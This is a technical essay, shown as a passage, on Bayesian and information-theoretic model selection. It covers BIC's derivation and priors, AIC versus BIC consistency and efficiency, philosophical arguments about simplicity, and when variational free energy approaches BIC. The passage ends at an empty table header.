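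Maurice Bartlett noted this in 1957, and Kass and Raftery call it Bartlett's paradox. A flat prior over an infinite range is worse because it has no definite height, so the Bayes factor contains an arbitrary constant. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) proposes "cake priors", which are meant to let researchers use diffuse priors without Bartlett's paradox. The resulting test is again a penalised likelihood ratio.

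BIC avoids the paradox, but only because it ignores the researcher's actual prior. For M1, its result corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 1. If the prior standard deviation is below 0.70, M1 wins under the exact calculation.

### A prior worth one observation

Kass and Wasserman identified a prior for which BIC is accurate. It is normal, centred on the smaller model's value $\theta_0$, with covariance $J^{-1}$. A single observation carries information $J$, so this prior holds as much information as one data point, which is why statisticians call it the unit-information prior. Its log density at the estimate is

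$$\log p(\hat\theta) = -\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\log|J| - \frac12(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top J\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

The first two terms cancel the other two dropped terms, leaving only the quadratic. For M1, $J$ is 1, so the unit-information prior has variance 1, and the remainder is $\tfrac12\times0.2^2 = 0.02$, as in the table.

In general, if the true parameters lie within about $1/\sqrt n$ of $\theta_0$, the quadratic is negligible and BIC's error falls from order 1 to order $1/\sqrt n$. (When the models share other parameters, the data's information about those must also be separate from its information about the tested ones.) If the true parameters lie farther away, the quadratic is not negligible, but the evidence is then usually decisive. With an average of 1 instead of 0.2, the remainder would be 0.5 nats and the gain in fit 50.

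The shape of the prior also matters a little. Jeffreys preferred a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. Replacing M1's normal prior with a Cauchy prior of the same scale adds about 0.27 nats to BIC's figure.

### Is that prior arbitrary?

Weakliem (1999), in *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, objected that BIC's implied Bayes factor is not guaranteed to be close to the Bayes factor from a prior that an observer would find appropriate, and that researchers would have to change their priors according to how the variables happen to be distributed. Suppose a regression estimates the difference between two groups, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation within each group. If the groups are equal in size, the unit-information prior on the difference has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. If one group makes up only 1% of the sample,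 it is about $10\sigma$. The rarity of a group is no reason to expect a bigger difference, yet the implied prior is five times as wide, which penalizes the larger model by 1.61 nats.

Raftery defends the prior as representing a common situation, in which the researcher has a little information but not much. He also reports that BIC has been more accurate in practice than its order-1 error suggests. Kass and Raftery recommend BIC as a standard reference for scientific reporting, alongside a check on other priors. That check takes little computation because, in large samples, changing the prior multiplies the evidence by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one, both evaluated at the estimate.

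Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors and accounting for model uncertainty in generalised linear models*, supplied a set of reference priors for this purpose. For regression coefficients on standardised variables, these priors have standard deviations from 1 to 5. Using the same range for the prior on M1's mean would give differences from +0.33 to +1.91, all favouring M0. These priors help a researcher whose uncertainty is that broad. They don't answer Weakliem's objection in a field where most effects are small, because a prior standard deviation of 0.5 would favour M1.

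BIC can also be defended by centring the unit-information prior on the estimate $\hat\theta$. The quadratic then disappears, and BIC is accurate however large the effect. But nobody can hold such a prior before seeing the data. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)*, call it a pseudo-prior and a problematic double use of the data. Berger (2012), in *Lecture 7*, says that it arguably favours complex models too much, since it places each model's prior where that model fits best. Weakliem complained that BIC leans towards models that are too simple. The two criticisms are compatible, because Weakliem and Berger judge BIC against different priors.

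Bayarri and colleagues' alternative is to choose a real prior and keep its contribution. Their criterion applies Laplace's method to the likelihood alone and combines the result with a heavy-tailed prior, close to a Cauchy, for which the integral has a closed form. On the half scale, and with no parameters common to all the models, it is

$$\mathrm{PBIC} = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1+n_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{1-e^{-v_i}}{\sqrt2\,v_i}$$

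The sums run over parameters rotated so that their estimates are uncorrelated. Each parameter has its own effective sample size $n_i$, and $v_i$ is its squared estimate divided by the product of $(1+n_i)$ and the estimate's sampling variance. For M1, $n_1 = 100$ and $v_1 = 0.04$, so PBIC is 0.67 nats higher than for M0, while BIC is 0.30 nats higher. In this normal example, 0.67 is the exact answer for the chosen prior.

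PBIC makes its prior explicit, but someone still has to choose it. *Discussion of 'Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)'* (2019) praises the approach but finds that the prior "seems a little artificial". As a simpler fix, it proposes putting the dropped terms back into BIC.

### What counts as an observation

The derivation requires the total curvature of the log-likelihood to be $nJ$, with $J$ roughly constant. Kass and Raftery conclude that $n$ should be the rate at which that curvature grows, which is not always the number of rows in a data file. For a table of counts, $n$ is the number of people counted, not the number of cells. In survival analysis, Raftery recommends using the number of deaths or other events, because subjects without an event contribute much less information.

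Correlation between observations reduces the number. Berger considers $n$ measurements of one mean, every pair of which has correlation $\rho$, and gives the effective sample size as

$$n_e = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred measurements give as much information about the mean as 9.2 independent ones, and no number of measurements gives more than ten independent ones would. The penalty for the mean falls from 2.30 nats to 1.11.

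Data on students within schools raise the same difficulty. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, found that SPSS, R and Mplus compute BIC for such data from the total number of students, while a standard SAS procedure uses the number of schools. With 100 schools of 25 students, the penalty per parameter is 3.91 nats if $n$ is the number of students and 2.30 if it is the number of schools. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) also reports that software packages disagree, and replaces $n$ with an effective sample size.

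Cho and colleagues worked out how fast the information about each parameter grows, and neither convention is right for every parameter. The penalty for the effect of a school's funding, for example, should use the number of schools as the sample size, because testing more students in the same schools reveals little more about that effect. The penalty for the effect of a student's study time should use the number of students if the model assumes the effect is the same in every school. If the effect varies between schools, the penalty for its average should use the number of schools.

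Getting $n$ wrong by a fixed factor $c$ changes the penalty by $\tfrac12\log c$ per parameter, a constant of the same order as the terms that BIC already drops. Raftery notes that for one class of models, two different definitions of $n$ both satisfy the basic approximation. The mistake is far more serious when information grows at a different rate from the number of observations. Bayarri and colleagues discuss a counterexample by David Findley, in which observation $i$ equals $\theta/\sqrt i$ plus standard normal noise. Later observations carry less and less information about $\theta$, so the total information grows only as $\log n$. Adding $\theta$ to the model improves the fit by about $\tfrac12\theta^2\log n$ nats, while the BIC penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$. If $\theta$ is nonzero and between −1 and 1, BIC therefore selects the false model $\theta=0$ as the data accumulate. Using the effective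 sample size, about $\log n$, reduces the penalty to roughly $\tfrac12\log\log n$, and BIC then selects the true model.

Bayarri and colleagues say that defining the effective sample size is the hardest part of their method. They give a formula for linear models, but only a starting point for other models.

The number of parameters can be ambiguous as well. Suppose a model has 50 group means drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, plus an unknown noise variance. It has 53 parameters if the group means are counted, but three if they are integrated out, which is possible because their distribution is known given the other parameters. The evidence is the same for both versions. Bayarri and colleagues argue that the right count is three if BIC is to approximate that evidence.

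## What reason do AIC and BIC give for preferring a simpler model?

AIC penalizes extra parameters because estimating a parameter that the model does not need makes its predictions worse. BIC penalizes them for a Bayesian reason: a model that could fit many different data sets gives less probability to each of them. AIC aims to predict new data and BIC aims to identify the true model, and no criterion can fully achieve both.

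### Finding the truth and predicting well

BIC is consistent, but AIC is not. A criterion is consistent if, whenever the true model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it tends to 1 as the data accumulate. When several candidates contain the truth, "the true model" means the smallest of them.

*Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) compares this property with another, called efficiency. A criterion is efficient if the ratio of the selected model's prediction loss to the best candidate's, both measured beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches one as the sample grows. Suppose the truth is an exponential curve and the candidates are polynomials. No polynomial is exactly right, but higher degrees come closer, so the best degree rises with the sample size. AIC is efficient in cases like this, where every candidate is false, and BIC is not. If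 one of the candidates is true, BIC is efficient, but AIC is not if a larger candidate also contains the truth.

In the running example, suppose the true mean is 0, so that M1's parameter is unnecessary. Fitting it still improves the fit by $\tfrac12Z^2$ nats, where $Z$ is the sample average measured in standard errors and has a standard normal distribution. AIC selects M1 if this gain exceeds 1 nat, which requires $Z$ to be more than 1.41 from zero. This happens 15.7% of the time however large $n$ is, because neither the threshold nor the distribution of $Z$ depends on $n$. BIC's threshold for the distance of $Z$ from zero is $\sqrt{\log n}$, which rises with $n$, so its probability of selecting M1 falls toward zero.

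The opposite error is to miss a parameter that matters. If the true mean is 0.2 and $n=100$, then $Z$ scatters around 2, and BIC misses the effect more than half the time:

| True mean | n | AIC selects M1 | BIC selects M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15.7% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 15.7% | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 72% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, ran a similar test, fitting polynomials of degree one to five to data generated from a cubic. In 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size, BIC selected the cubic 52% of the time with 10 observations, 93% with 50 and 99% with 1,000. AIC selected it 47%, 76% and 78% of the time.

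When an effect is small, the true model is not always the one that predicts best. If the true mean is 0.05, M1 is the true model at every sample size, but estimating the mean improves predictions only with more than 400 observations. AIC selects M1 more than half the time from about 800 observations, and BIC from about 3,200. So between 400 and 3,200 observations, BIC usually selects a model that is false and predicts worse than M1.

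### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that under mild conditions on the candidate models, no criterion can combine BIC's consistency with AIC's worst-case guarantee. The worst case, for each sample size, is the true parameter value at which the selected model predicts worst. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error at that value can shrink as fast as $1/n$, and a criterion that achieves this rate, as AIC does, is called minimax-rate optimal.

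For M0 and M1 the cost is easy to calculate. The figures below are the average number of nats lost in predicting $n$ new observations, compared with somebody who knows the true mean:

| n | AIC, true mean 0 | AIC, worst true mean | BIC, true mean 0 | BIC, worst true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 2.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 0.83 | under 0.01 | 3.86 |

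Always fitting the mean, without any selection, would lose 0.50 nats everywhere.

The proof, which Song goes through in detail, treats model selection as a hypothesis test. A consistent criterion must select M1 with vanishing probability when the true mean is 0. For a test of whether the mean is above zero, the most powerful rule selects M1 when the sample average exceeds a threshold, and that probability vanishes only if the threshold, in standard errors, grows without limit. If the true mean is halfway to the threshold, the rule will nearly always select M0, and the resulting loss is half the square of the mean's distance from zero in standard errors, which also grows without limit. Since this rule is the most powerful one, no other consistent criterion can keep the loss bounded.

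The mean at which BIC performs worst falls from about 0.23 at a hundred observations to 0.029 at ten thousand. Any fixed nonzero mean eventually passes the threshold, so BIC can be consistent even though its worst case deteriorates.

Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, adds that averaging over the models, including Bayesian averaging, does not avoid the conflict. The quantitative form of the theorem is that if the probability of wrongly selecting the larger model falls as $q_n$, the worst-case squared error is at least of order $(-\log q_n)/n$. A criterion whose probability of this mistake falls faster therefore has a larger worst-case error.

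BIC's penalty is not the only consistent one, either. The Hannan–Quinn criterion, designed for time series, is also consistent, and its penalty per parameter is slightly more than $\log\log n$ on the half scale. At ten thousand observations that is a little over 2.22 nats, compared with 4.61 for BIC. The reason for choosing $\tfrac12\log n$ in particular therefore has to come from the Bayesian calculation.

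Some of the strengths of AIC and BIC can still be combined. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to judge whether one of the candidates is effectively true, then applies BIC if so and AIC if not, which is efficient in both situations. The bridge criterion, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, is also efficient in both situations but uses a single penalty proportional to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1k$. The tenth parameter adds a tenth as much to the penalty as the first, so the penalty rises steeply when small models fit well and slowly when only large ones do. This criterion is also consistent when a candidate is true. Neither method contradicts Yang's theorem, which concerns the worst truth at each sample size, because efficiency is defined for one fixed truth at a time.

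### Simplicity as a means to prediction

Philosophers had long asked why scientists should prefer simple theories. One traditional answer is that the world is simple, but that is hard to establish without already trusting simple theories. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued instead that Akaike's result lets data count as evidence about what form a curve should take. Earlier accounts of curve fitting held that data could not indicate the form, so prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory had to settle it.

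They value simplicity only as a means to predictive accuracy, their name for the expected log-likelihood of new data, which AIC estimates. If two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters has the higher estimated accuracy. The larger model has the higher estimate only if its maximized log-likelihood is greater by more than the difference in $k$.

The argument doesn't depend on how simple the world is. If the truth is complicated, more data will reveal it, because the gain in fit grows with $n$ while AIC's penalty stays the same. The argument does require new data to come from the same source as the old, as does any inference from past to future.

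Forster and Sober applied the same reasoning to unified theories. Suppose two quantities have the same value in one theory but can have different values in another. The unified theory has one fewer parameter, so it scores better unless separate values improve the fit by more than 1 nat. This gives a reason to prefer unification without assuming that nature is unified.

The proposal attracted attention partly because it was so definite. In his chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection*, John Norton recalls that philosophers usually treated simplicity as an abstruse notion that took great insight to apply, so a statistical rule with a simplicity condition built in was "quite a revelation".

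### Does inconsistency undermine the argument?

Critics of Forster and Sober often object that AIC is inconsistent. No matter how much data there is, AIC keeps a surplus parameter 15.7% of the time, which looks like a poor way to favor simpler models.

The complaint has less force when the goal is prediction. If the true mean is 0, M1 is still true, because it allows a mean of 0. With a large sample, its fitted mean is very close to 0, so it predicts almost as well as M0. AIC's average loss is then 0.29 nats over $n$ new observations, or 0.0029 nats per observation at $n=100$ and 0.000029 at $n=10{,}000$. This loss is small enough to ignore for prediction, but the 15.7% matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a drug has any effect, because it is the rate of false discoveries among drugs that do nothing.

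An unbiased estimate of accuracy does not guarantee a good choice of model. Zhang and colleagues point out that selection depends on the difference between two scores, and that the error in this difference can be as large as the difference itself. With a true mean of 0 and $n=100$, M0 predicts new data better than M1 by 0.5 nats on average. AIC estimates this advantage correctly on average, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats across samples. Akaike's theorem therefore justifies the estimate more directly than it justifies always selecting the model with the lowest score.

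In 1997 the philosopher I. A. Kieseppä stated the theorem rigorously and gave both cases in which it holds and counterexamples in which it fails. Curves of the form $a\sin(bx)$ show how it can fail. They have only two parameters, but for almost any choice of $x$ positions, a large enough $a$ and a suitable frequency $b$ bring such a curve as close as one likes to any finite set of points. The quadratic approximation behind AIC does not describe that flexibility, so a penalty of 2 nats is far too low. Forster and Sober's argument covers models for which $k$ is a good estimate of the overfitting, and a model with few parameters may not meet that condition.

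Even in ordinary regression, the model with fewer parameters does not always predict better. David Findley's *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of misspecified regression models in which the model with more parameters predicts an independent copy of the data better. The difference in fit between the two models stays bounded, so BIC, like every consistent criterion of its kind, almost always selects the smaller one in large samples. In one pair, the model with one predictor overfits more than the model with two.

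### Which hypotheses belong together?

AIC and BIC score families of hypotheses, which the researcher has to choose. In the running example, M1 contains every possible mean and scores 1 nat better than M0 on AIC. But a researcher could look at the data and propose a new model, "the mean is 0.2". It fits as well as M1's best member and has no adjustable parameters, so it scores 2 nats better than M0 and beats both. The same can be done with any model and any data, and then simplicity no longer affects the choice, because the best-fitting hypothesis always wins. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem and raised it against their own proposal, but it affects BIC too.

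Their solution was to argue that we have reason to distrust such a score even though it is statistically unbiased. They compared it to a kitchen scale whose owner tosses a coin, then adds 10 kg to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The readings are right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this reading is too high. Likewise, a very small family that lies very close to the data probably has a score that is too good.

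Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this would also cast suspicion on a simple theory that deserves its success. Suppose a physicist has theoretical grounds for one exact curve, and new data then fit it almost perfectly. Like the fabricated model, this one is tiny and close to the data, but its score is excellent evidence that it predicts well. They argue that the important difference is whether the researcher had a reason to consider the model independently of the data.

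They tested this with ten million simulated data sets of a hundred points each. For each data set, they built a parameter-free model from the best-fitting cubic, and its score was too good by 4.00 nats on average. That equals AIC's penalty for a cubic's four coefficients, so the model's entire advantage over the cubic family was illusory. They then fixed one cubic in advance, close to the truth, and looked only at the data sets whose best-fitting cubic was close to it. On those data sets, the fixed model scored 3.22 nats better than the cubic family on average, and only 0.43 nats of that was error.

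This diagnosis seems better to me. On this view, the parameter count $k$ measures how much the researcher adjusted the model to the data, and the correction fails if some of the adjustment happened outside the model.

It also limits Forster and Sober's claim that the data can determine a curve's form without background theory, because the list of candidates still has to come from that theory.

A long list of candidate models causes a similar problem even if none of them was built from the data. With 50 irrelevant, uncorrelated predictors and a hundred observations, AIC would keep about eight predictors on average and BIC between one and two. To correct for this, the extended BIC penalizes the search as well as the number of parameters. It adds up to $\log\binom{d}{k}$ nats for choosing $k$ predictors out of $d$, which is 3.91 nats for choosing one out of 50.

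### The Bayesian reason

The evidence penalizes flexibility without any correction for overfitting. A model's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a model that allows for many outcomes can give only a little probability to each. M0 puts 95% of its probability on sample averages within 0.196 of zero. With a prior of variance 1 on the mean, M1 puts only 15% there and spreads the rest over averages that are very unlikely under M0. The density at the observed average of 0.2 is 0.54 under M0 and 0.39 under M1, so the Bayes factor is 1.39 in favour of M0. If the average had been 0.5, the Bayes factor would have favoured M1 by more than 20,000.

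This reasoning does not assume that the world is simple either. Both models can start with a probability of one half, and M0 gains only because it predicted a narrower range of outcomes and the data fell roughly within it. A model with many parameters and narrow priors can make more concentrated predictions than a model with one parameter and a wide prior, so the argument does not by itself favor fewer parameters. BIC adds that preference by assuming a standard width for every prior.

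The sub-family trick fails here because, as Fatollahi and Alishahi explain, a continuous prior gives any single curve a probability of zero, and no fit, however close, can raise it. If a theory had already given that curve a positive probability, a close fit would rightly make it much more probable.

Nested models are harder for Bayesians because M1 is true whenever M0 is, so M0 can never be more probable than M1, whatever the data. One remedy is to remove the value 0 from M1 and compare "the mean is 0" with "the mean is not 0". Forster and Sober found this unsatisfactory because it changes the question, and Fatollahi and Alishahi know of no fully satisfactory answer. For many scientific purposes, though, researchers want to answer the changed question. A researcher testing a drug, for example, wants to know whether its effect is zero. The calculation also stays the same, because removing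 a single point from a continuous prior doesn't change M1's evidence.

In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, David Dowe, Steve Gardner and Graham Oppy defended a different Bayesian method, minimum message length. It uses a two-part message that states a hypothesis and then the data encoded using that hypothesis, and it selects the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest. A more complicated hypothesis takes longer to state, so it must shorten the second part by more than it lengthens the first. Picking a curve after seeing the data gives no advantage, because the message still has to specify the curve. They argue that AIC can be inconsistent or even undefined, and that it does worse than their method in small samples. The inconsistency matters less if the aim is prediction, and AICc corrects some of the small-sample weakness, but the sub-family problem favours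 methods that count the length of the stated hypothesis.

In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), Sober later distinguished cases in which the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable from cases in which simplicity helps to estimate predictive accuracy. If two students hand in identical essays, a common source makes the match far more probable than independent work would, and this comparison doesn't require counting parameters. AIC belongs to the second kind of case. Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), arguing that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject. The sub-family problem supports at least part of that view, since neither AIC nor BIC determines which models a researcher should compare.

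## When does variational free energy turn into BIC?

In a regular model with a fixed number of parameters, the difference between variational free energy and BIC approaches a constant as the data accumulate. The constant depends on the prior and on the family of distributions from which $q$ is chosen. It can change which of two nearly tied models scores better, but with enough data both scores select the same model.

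### How far the bound lies above the evidence

Variational free energy $F(q)$ equals the Bayes free energy plus the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. The Bayes free energy is the same for every $q$. Zhang and Yang (2023) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* that lowering $F(q)$ therefore brings $q$ closer to the posterior and the bound closer to the evidence.

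In the running example, M1 has a free mean with a prior variance of 1, and its exact posterior is normal with mean 0.198 and standard deviation 0.0995. If $q$ is normal with the same mean but half the posterior variance, the free energy rises by 0.10 nats. With twice the posterior variance, it rises by 0.15 nats. If the standard deviation of $q$ is 0.01, the increase is 1.80 nats, and each tenfold narrowing after that adds another 2.30. A $q$ that puts all its probability on one value of a continuous parameter has infinite free energy.

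Variational free energy turns into BIC when $q$ keeps some width and that width shrinks as the data accumulate. BIC uses a single best-fitting parameter value, but it is not the free energy of a $q$ concentrated entirely on that value.

### Attias's large-sample limit

Attias (2013), in *Inferring Parameters and Structure of Latent Variable Models by Variational Bayes*, a 1999 conference paper that went online in 2013, worked out what happens to the two terms of the free energy as $n$ grows. The posterior becomes sharply peaked around the best-fitting parameters, with a covariance that shrinks as $1/n$. For the misfit term, Attias therefore used the misfit at the peak alone. For the complexity term, he replaced $q$ with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance. Its width along each parameter shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so its log density at the peak grows as $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$.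 The KL divergence is the average of $\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta)$, which gives

$$F \approx -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log n - \log p(\hat\theta)$$

The first two terms are BIC. Attias obtained BIC alone under two conditions, a flat prior and an exact posterior over the hidden variables.

Hidden variables are unobserved quantities attached to the data points, such as each point's cluster. Attias's $q$ treats them as independent of the parameters to make the calculation manageable. If $q$'s distribution for the hidden variables is only approximate, the misfit term stays above the negative of the maximised log-likelihood.

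A flat prior adds the same amount to the free energy for every parameter value, but that amount need not be zero. A flat prior over a range of width $W$ has density $1/W$, so it adds $\log W$ for each parameter. If we restore the constants that Attias left out, M1 gets BIC's score when $W$ is $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.51. A flat prior 100 units wide adds 3.69 nats to that score, and a very wide one leads back to Bartlett's paradox.

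When $q$ covers the parameters, the free energy already includes the BIC penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, so adding it again would count it twice. This mistake is easy to make because two different scores are called "variational BIC". *Latent-Class Poisson-Lognormal Mixed Models for Clustering Multivariate Longitudinal Count Data* (2026) defines it as a bound on the log-likelihood with the usual BIC penalty added by hand. That score needs the penalty because its bound covers only the hidden variables, while the parameters are point estimates. The other score, which You and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the free energy with nothing added. According to Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data*, this second score agrees with BIC to first order in linear regression.

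### Half a nat per parameter changes sides

Attias's limit gives the total to the order BIC requires, but splits it only approximately into misfit and complexity. He noted that evaluating the misfit only at the posterior's peak causes a relative error of order $1/n$. Because the misfit grows in proportion to $n$, the absolute error does not shrink as $n$ increases.

The quadratic approximation gives its size. With $J$ again the curvature of the log-likelihood per data point, a large-sample posterior has covariance $J^{-1}/n$, and

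$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(y\mid\theta)] \approx -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top J(\theta-\hat\theta)\big] = -\log p(y\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}$$

Parameters drawn from $q$ fit slightly worse than the best ones, by half a nat for each parameter on average. The complexity term is lower by the same amount:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) \approx \frac{k}{2}\log n - \frac{k}{2} - \log p(\hat\theta) - \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\log|J|$$

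In the sum the two halves cancel, leaving the result of Laplace's method. For M1 with a prior variance of 1, the exact figures are:

| M1's score minus M0's | Misfit | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy, misfit averaged over q | −1.505 | +1.832 | +0.327 |
| Free energy, misfit at the posterior mean | −2.000 | +2.327 | +0.327 |
| BIC | −2.000 | +2.303 | +0.303 |

The first two rows split the same number differently between fit and penalty. BIC measures fit at a single point, as the second row does, so its penalty corresponds to the KL divergence plus half a nat per parameter. With 20 parameters, 100 observations and a unit-information prior centred near the estimate, BIC's penalty is 46.1 nats and the KL divergence is about 36.1.

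### What a factorised posterior costs

These calculations use the exact posterior. In practice, researchers often choose a $q$ that treats the parameters as independent, so that $q(\theta)=q_1(\theta_1)\cdots q_k(\theta_k)$. This factorised, or mean-field, approximation is easy to compute, but it cannot represent correlations between parameters.

If the posterior is normal with covariance $J^{-1}/n$, the best factorised $q$ has the same mean and gives parameter $i$ the variance $1/(nJ_{ii})$. Its divergence from the posterior is

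$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y)\big) = \frac12\log\frac{\prod_i J_{ii}}{|J|}$$

The gap does not depend on the sample size, which cancels. In a regression with noise variance 1 and two standardised predictors whose correlation is 0.9, the information matrix $J$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its determinant is $1-0.81=0.19$, so the gap is $-\tfrac12\log 0.19 = 0.83$ nats.

The data in this regression determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than their difference, so the posterior is a long, thin ridge. A factorised $q$ has to fit inside this ridge, so its standard deviation for each coefficient is only 44% of the correct one. Wang and Blei (2018) proved in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* that, under conditions similar to those for an ordinary posterior, a factorised posterior concentrates on the true parameters but is typically too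 narrow.

Giving each coefficient a normal prior with variance 1 makes the gap slightly smaller in small samples. The posterior is still exactly normal, so these figures are exact:

| n | Gap from factorising | BIC's penalty for the two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 9.21 |

The gap can be much larger. It is 1.96 nats in the limit at a correlation of 0.99, and 9.26 nats for ten predictors with every pairwise correlation at 0.9. With a hundred observations, BIC's penalty for ten coefficients is 23.0 nats, so factorising would add 40% to it.

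The gap also depends on the choice of parameters. If the two coefficients are replaced with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, the information matrix becomes diagonal and the gap falls to zero. The likelihood, prior, predictions and Bayes free energy don't change. Two researchers with the same model and data could therefore report variational free energies 0.83 nats apart.

A less drastic approximation groups some parameters into blocks and assumes independence only between blocks. Zhang and Yang show that its limiting gap is never larger than that of the fully factorised version, and they recommend it wherever it is computationally feasible.

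### Zhang and Yang's theorem

For a long time, researchers selected models by the bound without a proof that this was sound. *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (2018) quotes a 2017 review's statement that "selecting based on a bound is not justified in theory". The 2018 paper partly justified the practice by proving that the selected model estimates the distribution of the data nearly as well as the best candidate. Whether the bound would find the true model remained an open question.

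Zhang and Yang answered this for regular models. They consider independent observations and a fixed number of parameters, and they do not require the model to contain the truth. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. Their assumptions are:

- The prior density is positive at $\theta^*$ and smooth around it, and its logarithm changes no faster than a polynomial farther away.
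- The log-likelihood has three continuous derivatives of controlled size. The same holds for the log probability of the hidden variables given the data and the parameters, if there are any.
- The information matrix $J$ is positive definite at $\theta^*$, and the covariance matrix of the score is invertible.
- Statistical tests can tell $\theta^*$ from distant parameters, with error probabilities that fall exponentially in $n$.

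Under these assumptions, the best factorised $q$ approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Write $J_c$ for the information that a data point would carry if its hidden variable were visible too. The excess of each score over the Bayes free energy then approaches a constant:

$$F(\hat q) + \log p(y) \;\to\; \frac12\log\frac{\prod_i (J_c)_{ii}}{|J|}$$

$$\mathrm{BIC} + \log p(y) \;\to\; \log p(\theta^*) + \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\log|J|$$

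Without hidden variables, $J_c$ equals $J$ and the first constant is the gap from the regression example. The second constant is minus the sum of the terms that Schwarz dropped. The prior density appears only in BIC's error, because the free energy already includes the prior. BIC's error also contains a term proportional to $k$.

Hidden variables widen the gap because $q$ uses the same distribution over them for all parameter values. Probit regression, for example, models each yes-or-no outcome as the sign of a hidden normal score. If yes and no are about equally likely for everyone, seeing the scores would give $\pi/2$ times as much information about the coefficients as seeing the outcomes. The gap is then $\tfrac12\log(\pi/2)=0.23$ nats per coefficient, even if $q$ keeps all the correlations between coefficients.

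### Why a constant gap does not change the choice in the end

Suppose one of the candidates is the true model, meaning the smallest model that contains the true distribution. A candidate that excludes the true distribution fits worse by an amount proportional to $n$. A larger candidate that contains it fits slightly better, but the improvement grows more slowly than $\log n$, while BIC adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ for each extra parameter. In both cases the true model's lead under BIC grows without limit. The variational free energy differs from BIC by a bounded amount for each model, so it also ranks the true model first once $n is large enough, and is therefore consistent, like BIC.

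BIC's penalty for a surplus parameter can take many observations to outweigh the constants. If the constants favour a model with one surplus parameter by 3 nats, the penalty exceeds that only after about 400 observations. In the running example, M0 leads M1 by only about 0.3 nats, so a gap of 0.83 nats on M0's side would have reversed the result.

The proof does not show how large a sample must be for the constants to be accurate. Its error bound is an unspecified factor times $(\log n)^3/\sqrt n$, which rises until about 400 observations and is still 2.6 at a million. Evidence about realistic sample sizes therefore has to come from simulations.

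Zhang and Yang also cover the case in which every candidate is false. They show that the selected model's average divergence from the truth is at most the smallest sum of approximation error and $\tfrac{k\log n}{2n}$ among the candidates, plus remainders that vanish as $n$ grows. One remainder contains the cube of the number of candidates, so the guarantee is weak when there are many candidates.

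### The constants in simulations

Zhang and Yang first checked the constants on data from three equally likely normal clusters centred at $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. The prior on each centre was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Their formula puts the variational free energy above BIC by 0.68 nats when $\Delta$ is 1, 2.68 when it is 3 and 6.68 when it is 5. The difference grows because the prior makes centres far from 0 less plausible, and BIC doesn't include the prior. At sample sizes from about 55 to 3,000, the simulated differences were fairly close to these values.

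In probit regressions with up to 20 coefficients, a $q$ that kept the correlations between coefficients approximated the evidence best overall. The fully factorised $q$ came next, and BIC had the largest error. This ranking is partly due to the prior, which had a standard deviation of 10 and was wider than the prior that suits BIC.

A better approximation did not necessarily change the selected model. With 1,000 observations and ten candidate predictors, five of which mattered, the free energy, BIC and the exact evidence all selected the right five when the effects were strong. AIC added a sixth when neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.8. When the effects were weak, the free energy, BIC and the exact evidence all missed some of the real predictors.

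A harder test had 100 predictors, all of them relevant, with each coefficient 20% smaller than the one before. Many of the effects were too small to be worth estimating. The table gives averages for the number of predictors selected and medians for the test loss, which is the misfit per new observation in nats:

| Correlation of neighbours | n | Predictors: free energy | AIC | BIC | Test loss: free energy | AIC | BIC |
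|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
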